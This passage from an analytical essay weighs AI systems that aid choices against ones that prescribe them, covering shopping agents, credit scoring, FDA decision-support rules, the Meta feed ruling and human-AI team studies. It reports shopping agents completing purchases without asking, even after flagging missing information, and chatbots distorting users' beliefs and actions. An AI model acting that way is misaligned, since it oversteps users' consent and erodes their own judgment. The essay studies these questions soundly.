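Appearing near the top of the search results made no clear difference here. This doesn't contradict Ursu, because the margin of error is about four points either way, and people choosing one book to keep may look further than people comparing hotels.

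The labelled version is the hardest to reconcile with the four conditions. Participants could see other books and turn down the suggestion without penalty, knew that the chatbot would promote some titles, and had not yet committed to anything. More than half still chose a sponsored book. Meeting the conditions shows that someone was able to refuse, but it doesn't rule out steering.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of the keepers changed their minds. The rest may have liked the book, or a dollar may have been too little to make them reconsider.

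### Agents that buy

When an agent completes a purchase, the person loses the usual chance to refuse. People seem wary of this. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase.

Shimizu and colleagues studied where people draw that line. They gave fifteen people profiles of shoppers and asked them to judge, as those shoppers, how far an agent should go in 270 cases. The agent could leave the product alone, ask before buying it, or buy it without asking. Most answers favored asking first. The researchers then gave sixteen AI models cases like these, changing details such as the return policy, the price, or whether the product information addressed the shopper's main concern.

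The models bought too readily, even when the product suited the shopper poorly or when they had themselves reported that important information was missing. This was partly because they had been told that the user didn't want interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. But real customers may well give such instructions. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents playing shoppers could leave without buying, but they put something in the cart in 76 of 80 sessions.

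People differ on when an agent should ask them before choosing, but each person is fairly consistent. After learning from 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple program predicted that person's other answers with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any of the models under any of the instructions tested. What it learned about clothes didn't carry over to hotels. A customer could use such a program to decide in advance when the agent must ask, which preserves some freedom to refuse, but answering 30 to 40 questions for each kind of product is a lot of work.

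#### What the agent picks

Agents are also more likely to choose products in certain positions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings and labels. All three of the main models they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, chose products in the top row more often, although the columns they chose most often differed. The researchers estimate that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often.

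Effort explains why people favour the top of a list, but it doesn't explain this result, since the agents received all eight products in a single image. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced it. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. The customer may think the agent works for them, but the shop can influence its choice through the layout of a page the customer never sees.

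These were 2025 models, and newer ones may have different biases. But customers can't assume an update removes them. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found that superficial cues easily change what shopping agents choose.

#### Overruling the agent

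In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 employees accepted their agents' deals in advance. Each received a $100 budget, and the company's model Claude interviewed them before agents traded their belongings. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, nobody approved individual deals during the run, participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) adds that people represented by weaker models got worse deals but did not appear to notice. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of whether they would have refused a deal if they had known what a better agent could get.

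People who keep a veto use it, sometimes to their own disadvantage. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The same AI model served as an advisor that proposed trades, a coach that commented on the player's own proposal, or a delegate that traded for the player. People could always choose to act without it. They preferred the advisor (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains.

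The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three versions. But with the advisor and the coach, players changed, overrode or ignored suggestions and drifted back toward the trades people make by themselves. Zhu and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that delegating made the individual player better off. Each chip had a known value to each player, so the quality of a trade could be measured objectively. Choosing a flat has no such measure, and a tenant who overrules an agent's choice may be correcting it.

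### A credit score that settles the loan

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely someone is to meet their payments. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing this score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender grants or refuses the loan.

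The court looked at what happened to applicants and observed that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The article also notes that the ruling applies even if bank staff take part in the procedure. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court read the GDPR as prohibiting such decisions in principle, even if no one objects. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

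The ruling would apply to the tired board, at least if its directors approved nearly every slide the consultant showed them, because it depends on how people use a recommendation and not on what the supplier calls it. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people relied on the recommendation. Two banks might each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, one because its staff copy the score into the file, and the other because its staff read every application and find that 98 are poor. To tell the banks apart, a researcher could give the staff old applications with randomly altered scores, much as Expedia's random lists separated a hotel's position from its quality. If refusals followed the altered scores, the staff would be relying on them.

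The ruling also differs from Roy's definition in whom it protects. Roy asked whether the decision-maker, here the bank, remained free, while the court was concerned with the applicant, who can't refuse the score however carefully the bank considers it. Because the rule covers only legal or similarly significant effects, it is unlikely to apply to the choice of the next video.

### Software that informs a doctor

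The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to classify software by its intended use, often before doctors have used it. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four criteria that such software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. Second, it must work with medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines. Third, it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing it. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

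The FDA interprets the judgment criterion as requiring software to offer options, so a ranked list of treatments meets it but a single specific instruction does not. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that this forced developers to invent alternatives when clinical guidelines recommended one best course. In January 2026 the FDA said it does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate" or changed its reading of the law. Software that gives a single answer is therefore still formally a device, even when the FDA doesn't enforce the rules.

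| The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | The FDA still regulates the software |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and treatment history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a treatment path for chronic back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |

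The revision makes sense, because padding a list with two unsuitable drugs gives a doctor no real freedom. The guidance's more useful point is that software for urgent, critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption, because a professional probably won't have time to review the reasons. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical tests, along with a notice when patient information is missing. Of the three legal tests, this one comes closest to checking whether a person can inspect the assumptions.

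Its weakness is that it depends on intended use. A doctor with thirty patients to see before lunch may accept every antibiotic the software suggests, even though none of the cases is urgent. A recommendation may also leave every option open but lower the amount of evidence a doctor wants before acting, as it did for people solving word puzzles. Under the European court's approach, the hospital's records could show heavy reliance on the software, but good prescribing might look like obedience.

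Software that gives recommendations directly to patients or carers counts as a device no matter how many options it offers, although the FDA's other policies may exempt it from enforcement. The exemption for software used by professionals is based on the assumption that they know enough to disagree with a recommendation.

### A feed setting that resets itself

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects the people who are shown recommendations. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, where users can choose between versions of the recommender system, to make that choice directly and easily accessible. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on a profile built from the user's data.

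Facebook and Instagram had such a version, but the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved between certain sections (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, in a fast-track procedure before the national election. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make the option easy to find, and said that having to choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue".

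Suppose a user opens the app fifteen times a day and needs three taps to turn off the profiled feed. If the setting resets each time, keeping it off takes 45 taps a day, or more than 16,000 a year. If the app remembers the setting, it takes three taps in total. The user can see the other option in both cases, so checking only whether that option exists would not distinguish them.

The court gave Meta two weeks, but an appeals court later extended the deadline to the end of the year. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users on 6 January 2026. It also appealed against the ruling itself, but the day before the hearing it withdrew all its objections except the procedural ones. Reuters reported in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) that the appeals court upheld the ruling on 10 March. The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May, Bits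 of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins there, Dutch users may get back the old design, which people elsewhere in the EU still have.

The ruling makes it easier to refuse the profiled feed, but only as a whole. A user who likes personalised posts but wants replies to count for less still can't change that weight. Article 27 entitles them to an explanation of the main factors, but the mayor could get more than that by asking the engineer to try another w.

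A lasting setting also helps only people who think to use it. In preliminary findings from July 2026, the European Commission said that features such as highly personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram shift the brain into "autopilot mode" and encourage compulsive use. Autoplay raises the same concern, since the next video starts before the viewer has decided whether to watch it. Fabbri asks whether people will use the controls if they get them. If few do, the number who switched can't show how many of the others like the profiled feed and how many never considered the alternative.

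## The arguments for aiding and for prescribing

Some people who leave Facebook's profiled feed on have never thought about the alternative, while others have considered it and are happy to let the platform choose. A designer who makes the second group choose for themselves gives them work they don't want, but one who only supplies an answer decides for people who might have wanted a say.

### Three steps toward aiding

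The case for aiding has three steps:

1. People often haven't formed their preferences when they face a decision.
2. So there is often no best option waiting for an adviser to find.
3. So the person who will live with the choice should form it.

None of this applies to someone who needs a printer cartridge that ten shops sell on identical terms except for price. The buyer wants the lowest price, and a program can find the shop that offers it.

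Finding the shortest route is just as simple if the driver only wants to arrive early. But Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025) point out in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that analysts usually minimise distance or time and much more rarely consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch. A driver may not know whether a good lunch is worth arriving ten minutes later until someone offers the choice.

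All three steps seem right for a student choosing between nursing and law. She has done neither job, and her tastes will partly depend on which one she enters. An adviser can still correct her about facts, such as what each job pays after ten years.

A patient whose infection responds to only one antibiotic needs to be told which one to take, but a patient with back pain may need help choosing between treatments. Suppose surgery leaves 10% of patients in pain and damages a nerve in another 5%, while physiotherapy leaves 40% in pain and damages no nerves. If the patient considers nerve damage k times as bad as continued pain, surgery is better when 10 + 5k is less than 40, which means k is below 6. A surgeon can estimate the percentages far better than the patient can, but can't work out k from surgical knowledge. A patient who has never had nerve damage may not have a value in mind either.

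The steps are stronger than the inferences that link them. One option can be best even when a person's preferences are unformed. If surgery left only 10% of patients in pain and never damaged a nerve, a patient who cared only about those two outcomes could choose it without thinking about k.

The lack of a best option also doesn't mean that the person should choose, since a coin or a program could choose instead. The argument is incomplete without a reason why it matters who chooses. An obvious reason is that the person bears the consequences, but decision-makers often don't. For example, the villagers are the ones who wait for an ambulance under the plan the mayor signs. This reason supports giving the villagers a say at least as much as it supports leaving the mayor free to decide.

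Another argument for aiding is that people improve their judgment by making choices. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* takes this argument from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who compared judgment to a muscle that is "improved only by being used". Someone who accepts good advice on every major choice for ten years might do well each time and still lose the ability to notice when the advice turns bad. The essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised with ChatGPT got 48% higher marks on the practice work but 17% lower marks in exams they took without it. Students are supposed to be learning, though, and few people would mind getting worse at routine purchases such as printer cartridges. Mill's argument matters more for skills that people need all their lives, such as managing money or judging whom to trust.

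### Attention and the wish to delegate

The case for prescribing is equally serious. First, deliberation takes time. Weighing evidence added about 20 seconds to a choice in Benk and Miller's word puzzles. If it added as much to everyday choices, someone who makes 100 small choices a day would spend an extra 33 minutes a day on them, or about 200 hours a year.

Whether the time is well spent depends on the stakes. If an hour is worth £15 to someone, 20 seconds are worth about 8p, and picking a slightly better song may not be worth even that. Ten hours spent comparing flats would be worth £150 to the same person. With a rent of £12,000 a year, they would make up for that time if the comparison led to a flat worth 1.25% more to them.

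The time deliberation takes is a strong reason not to deliberate over every post in a feed, but a weaker reason to let the platform set the rule that ranks the posts. Someone could spend ten minutes choosing that rule, which is as long as adding 20 seconds to each of 30 choices, and then let the program apply it thousands of times.

People also ask for answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A designer who withholds answers from these users on principle may leave them with no help.

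People can ask "should I take the job?" and still make the decision themselves, and 22% mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere too. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that independent researchers found that more than half of the conversations they studied involved delegating consequential tasks. But a person can delegate a consequential task, such as drafting a contract, without letting the chatbot decide whether to sign it.

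In the 2014 paper *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that an institution is paternalistic when it insists that people choose although they would rather not, because it overrides their wishes for their own good. He observes in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* that some people will pay a considerable amount to have someone else choose for them. So a designer who makes every user compare five criteria can't claim to be simply respecting their freedom. This objection doesn't apply to Roy's own definition of decision aiding, which covers only questions that a stakeholder has raised.

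Still, people sometimes regret what they asked for. Anthropic also analysed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. The resulting paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), describes users who asked the chatbot what to say before nearly every message to a romantic interest and sent its text almost unchanged.

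In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the chatbot's scripts or value judgments, and some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings. The rates are rough, because users who give ratings aren't typical and an AI model classified the conversations. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a request to delegate always matches what the person would want on reflection.

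### Does human intervention make results worse?

If an adviser knows more than the person it advises, letting the person overrule it may do harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

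People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better by itself. Two of the tasks, from the same experiment, show how that can happen:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Giving people the final word on hotel reviews led to 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews than leaving the decision to the AI. In bird classification, people and AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across all the experiments, the combination outperformed the better of the two by an effect size of 0.46 when people were stronger, and underperformed it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

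These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so a 2024 result could easily be out of date. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's findings for generative AI, which come from an almost entirely different set of papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
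|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the newer results apply to the last row, because few of the studies tested the AI alone. The effects also varied widely in both analyses. Even so, newer AI has not removed the loss. In decision tasks, the AI alone now does significantly better than people alone, so more decisions probably resemble the hotel review example than the bird example.

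Both analyses include only experiments that scored performance, such as accuracy or speed. They support letting a machine estimate the risk of nerve damage without interference, but no accuracy score can show that a patient's k is wrong. The comparison with "the better of the two" also assumes that someone knows beforehand which is better, and a person facing an unfamiliar task may not know.

Combining people and machines can also work better than using either alone when neither has the final word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research with more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind because people and AI models make different errors, which cancel out. The accuracy argument for prescribing is therefore partly an argument against a common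 arrangement in which the AI suggests a complete answer and one person accepts or changes it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after the AI had given its input.

It may be better for people and AI to handle different parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work this way did better on both comparisons. That finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The earlier analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to show a clear effect.

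### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2024) thinks AI can correct people's mistakes and leave them free to choose. *Brave New World?* defines a *choice engine* as a system that takes information about a person and their preferences, then recommends one or more options. A buyer might ask for a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and has eight hours of battery life. He has in mind engines that the law would authorise or require, to make up for missing information and for biases that harm people's own future interests.

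His main example is present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. He cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. If an efficient car cost $2,000 more than another but saved fuel worth $5,000 in today's money, such buyers would value the saving at $800 to $1,950. They would turn the car down and end up $3,000 worse off.

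Labels are the usual remedy, but Sunstein notes that calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. A choice engine could target only the people who would benefit from help.

Such an engine could aid or prescribe. It might label three cars Good, Better and Best and explain the order, which is close to what Roy meant by a recommendation. For pension plans, Sunstein describes a moderately paternalistic engine that makes people click through warnings before choosing a high-fee plan, and a highly paternalistic one that forbids the plan. He prefers to keep a high degree of freedom of choice. He also warns that engines may have biases of their own and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit people. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the defence and the call for legal safeguards, and adds that illiberal AI already exists.

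An honest engine can still be paternalistic. The main difficulty, identified in the Cosmos Institute essay, is that correcting a bias requires deciding what counts as one. The buyer who gave up $3,000 may have been short-sighted, or may have liked the look of the other car. Sunstein recognises that buyers can reasonably care more about safety, looks or performance than about fuel. He also recognises that the idea of present bias depends on the philosophical judgment that the buyer and the driver ten years later are the same person, and that the buyer should care about both. Most people would agree, but how much weight to give the future is still a value judgment, like the mayor's w.

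Sunstein answers such objections by saying that people can ignore the advice and that somebody has to arrange the options anyway. In an abstract posted by The Living Library, he argues that objecting to such influence in general is pointless because nobody can avoid it. Something must come first on a list, but that doesn't justify any particular order. Being able to ignore the advice also helps a buyer less if they don't know that the engine has applied a correction.

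It would help if, as Sunstein himself suggests, an engine ranked cars with and without the damage their emissions do to other people, so that buyers could see what difference it makes. The engine could do the same for present bias by showing which car is best if fuel savings count in full and which is best if they get as little weight as buyers usually give them. The buyer could then say whether giving them less weight was a mistake or a preference.

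### Who answers for advice that millions of people follow?

When an engineer advises one mayor, it is fairly clear who should be held responsible for the result. Bellenguez and colleagues examine what happens to that responsibility as the same kind of help reaches more people, using route planning as their running example.

Bellenguez and colleagues start with one client, a firm that wants shorter delivery rounds. A person who plans a round by hand can't find the optimum, so drivers keep a little slack, which they use for resting or talking to colleagues. An algorithm can remove that slack, though the client may never have asked for a harder working day. The analyst should foresee such effects in general, while the manager, who hears the drivers' complaints, is better placed to deal with particular cases. They also mention a scheme described by the operational researcher Russell Ackoff, in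 which the analysts had thought only of money. Workers rejected their optimised system of money rewards but accepted one that gave them free time.

Then the firm automates the work and gives the same software to all its transport departments. The analysts can no longer consult every manager, and the managers disagree with each other. Managers now see the rounds mainly through the software, which may have no field for fatigue or isolation. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that managers gradually lose the ability to notice such problems, a loss they call "ethical deskilling". They infer this from how the work changes and do not measure it.

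Finally, members of the public use route planners. Suppose a side street past a school saves a driver four minutes. Taking it may be a sensible choice for each driver, but if 600 do so every morning, the school gets heavy traffic. Bellenguez and colleagues call this a stacking effect. Drivers can't see it while driving, and unlike transport managers, they have no professional experience or code of ethics to guide them. The app may also hide alternatives from them. The researchers therefore question whether such users should still be called "decision-makers".

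That doubt goes a little too far. Bellenguez and colleagues define decision-makers as those with the power to make the decision, and a driver with three routes on the screen has that power. But the driver cannot see or control the combined effect of drivers' choices. Someone choosing a film has less need to, since the choice mostly affects the people watching.

#### A summer school redesigns the route planner

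In 2023 Bellenguez and colleagues gave the problem to participants at a summer school on responsibility and algorithms run by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The participants spent several hours considering how to design a route planner that took more account of ethics.

To protect privacy, they considered detecting traffic jams from satellite images or pooled phone signals instead of tracking each driver. To limit stacking, they considered encouraging car sharing and closing off routes through dense areas or past schools. Some also asked whether the tool should reduce travel altogether. They disagreed about which values mattered most, which led them to different technical choices.

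The exercise also covered the mathematics of finding the quickest route. The usual algorithms assume that any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, which can fail when travel times change during the day. Suppose a driver who reaches a bridge at 8:00 needs 40 minutes to cross it, while one who gets there at 8:10 needs only 20. The driver who took the quickest way to the bridge then reaches the far side at 8:40, ten minutes after the other. If entering a road later always means leaving it later, as is normally true in traffic, this problem doesn't arise and the students can adapt the algorithm. Once the objective is fixed, there is a right answer that can be proved, but the participants had no such proof to settle whether the objective should include the children at the school.

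This teaching exercise illustrates the researchers' point that analysts who design a mass service end up deciding political questions without a mandate. It doesn't show that a more ethical design would work, because nobody built the planner or tested it on drivers.

Their argument counts more against aid at scale than against prescribing. An app that explained the advantages of three routes would still send 600 cars past the school if most drivers preferred that route, whereas an app that told drivers where to go could spread them out. The proposal to close off certain streets is also a prescription. Their point about deskilling does count against prescribing, because a manager who only confirms the software's plans gets little practice at questioning them.

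Bellenguez and colleagues conclude that responsibility becomes diluted and that society as a whole must set limits. This is reasonable for deciding how much traffic a neighbourhood should bear, but if everyone is responsible, the residents near the school have nobody to complain to. The company that runs the app can count the cars it sends down each street and change their routes, so it should be held more responsible than the drivers for stacking effects, within limits that a public authority sets.

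### Matching the help to the decision

Meinard and Tsoukiàs offer a way to decide what kind of help a situation calls for. They replace the older categories they had criticised with four approaches, distinguished by what the analyst refuses to question. They illustrate each approach with an example about ambulance stations.

| Approach | What the analyst takes as fixed | How the analyst locates the stations |
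|---|---|---|
| Objectivist | The problem and the standard for solving it | Finds the fewest stations that reach every village within a set time |
| Conformist | What other people expect | Studies other regions and surveys, and proposes a plan unlikely to cause an outcry |
| Adjustive | The client's own preferences | Finds the plan that best fits the client's priorities |
| Reflexive | Nothing | Works out the problem with the client, who may really want residents to feel looked after |

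Meinard and Tsoukiàs choose among the approaches according to which constraint matters most. They recommend the objectivist approach if outside experts dictate the method, the conformist approach if everybody involved has an established role and the decision has to fit in, and the adjustive approach if the client's initiative comes first.

When no constraint dominates, the analyst considers how predictable the system is and how many people share the decision. The objectivist approach suits a predictable system with one decision-maker. If the system is unpredictable and several people decide, leaving any assumption unquestioned can cause serious errors, so the reflexive approach is better. If the system is unpredictable but only one person decides, the choice between the adjustive and reflexive approaches depends on how well that person already understands the complexity.

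The scheme gives sensible results when applied to everyday decisions. Choosing the printer cartridge calls for objectivist help, which in practice means an answer. Someone choosing what to wear to a colleague's wedding may want to know what the other guests will wear, so conformist help is enough. A laptop buyer with clear requirements needs adjustive help, such as a shortlist of laptops that meet them. The student choosing between nursing and law needs reflexive help, because neither the question nor her preferences are settled.

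Reflexive help is also the slowest kind, so the attention argument rules it out for most small choices. Choosing a film for the evening could raise deep questions about what someone wants from life, but few people want to discuss them every night.

The scheme works less well when the constraint is unfair. A feed's objective is fixed only because the platform has the power to fix it. Since the user can't change that objective, the method is fixed from the user's position, and the objectivist approach still seems to fit. Similarly, an insurer that pays for surgery but not physiotherapy fixes the patient's choice without making surgery the better treatment. Meinard and Tsoukiàs explain how to work within a binding constraint, but analysts need other grounds for objecting to one.

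A learned recommender is hard to place in the table. It is meant to fit each person's preferences, as adjustive help does. But it often infers those preferences from what similar people chose, which resembles the conformist approach, and it is optimized for an objective that users can't question. Users may think the system follows their own taste when its recommendations depend as much on other people's habits and the company's goals.

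### Letting people choose how much to delegate

A system can offer different people different kinds of help. Sunstein imagines a "Keep It Simple" version of a choice engine, with a few options and little information, and a "Tell Me Everything" version. People could pick one, or the AI could assign one by predicting which they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. Prediction would save time, but the AI would then be deciding how much of the choice to leave to the person.

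Sunstein's paper on active choosing offers a compromise in which a system asks people to choose but lets them accept a default instead. Nobody has to deliberate, but the choice of default matters a lot because people in a hurry will take it.

People don't always pick the level of delegation that gives the best results. The chip traders studied by Zhu and colleagues preferred an advisor, although only access to the delegate significantly raised their group's gains. This is a stronger reason to tell people how each level is likely to affect their results than to choose for them, because some people value making the trade themselves.

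How often a system consults the user is a poor measure of how well it divides the work. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) with mazes in which an AI model and a person each controlled a figure, and either figure could reach the target. On each turn, the model moved its own figure or gave the move to the person. The three models that could solve mazes reliably almost never gave the person the first move when the person had no advantage, but did so 77.5% to 82.5% of the time when the person's route was shorter. A fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, often involved the person, but regardless of who was closer.

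So an assistant that rarely asks may be good at knowing when a question is worth the interruption. The evidence is limited, since all four human players helped write the paper. Also, when the models gave the person control on a first move, they always recommended a direction, so they never gave up control completely. And in a maze, the advantage belongs to whoever is closer to the target, which anyone can measure in steps, whereas a patient has an advantage over a surgeon because only the patient can settle k.

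A workable design could divide decisions along that line. For the back pain, the system would estimate the percentages and calculate that the choice depends on whether k is above or below 6. It would then ask the patient about that one comparison and show them how people with nerve damage describe living with it. A patient who still prefers not to choose could leave the decision to the surgeon. For songs and printer cartridges, the system would act without asking, and the user could change the rule at any time.

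The right level of delegation can also vary with a person's state of mind. Someone calm on Sunday might want an assistant to draft work emails freely but never a message to a former partner. The same person, upset on Friday night, might ask for that message. The assistant could let users set a rule in advance, such as a delay until the next morning. The delay would go against what the person wants on Friday, but the person would have chosen it. A company that imposed the same delay on every user would be acting paternalistically, and might have to justify it with evidence of how many people regret such messages.
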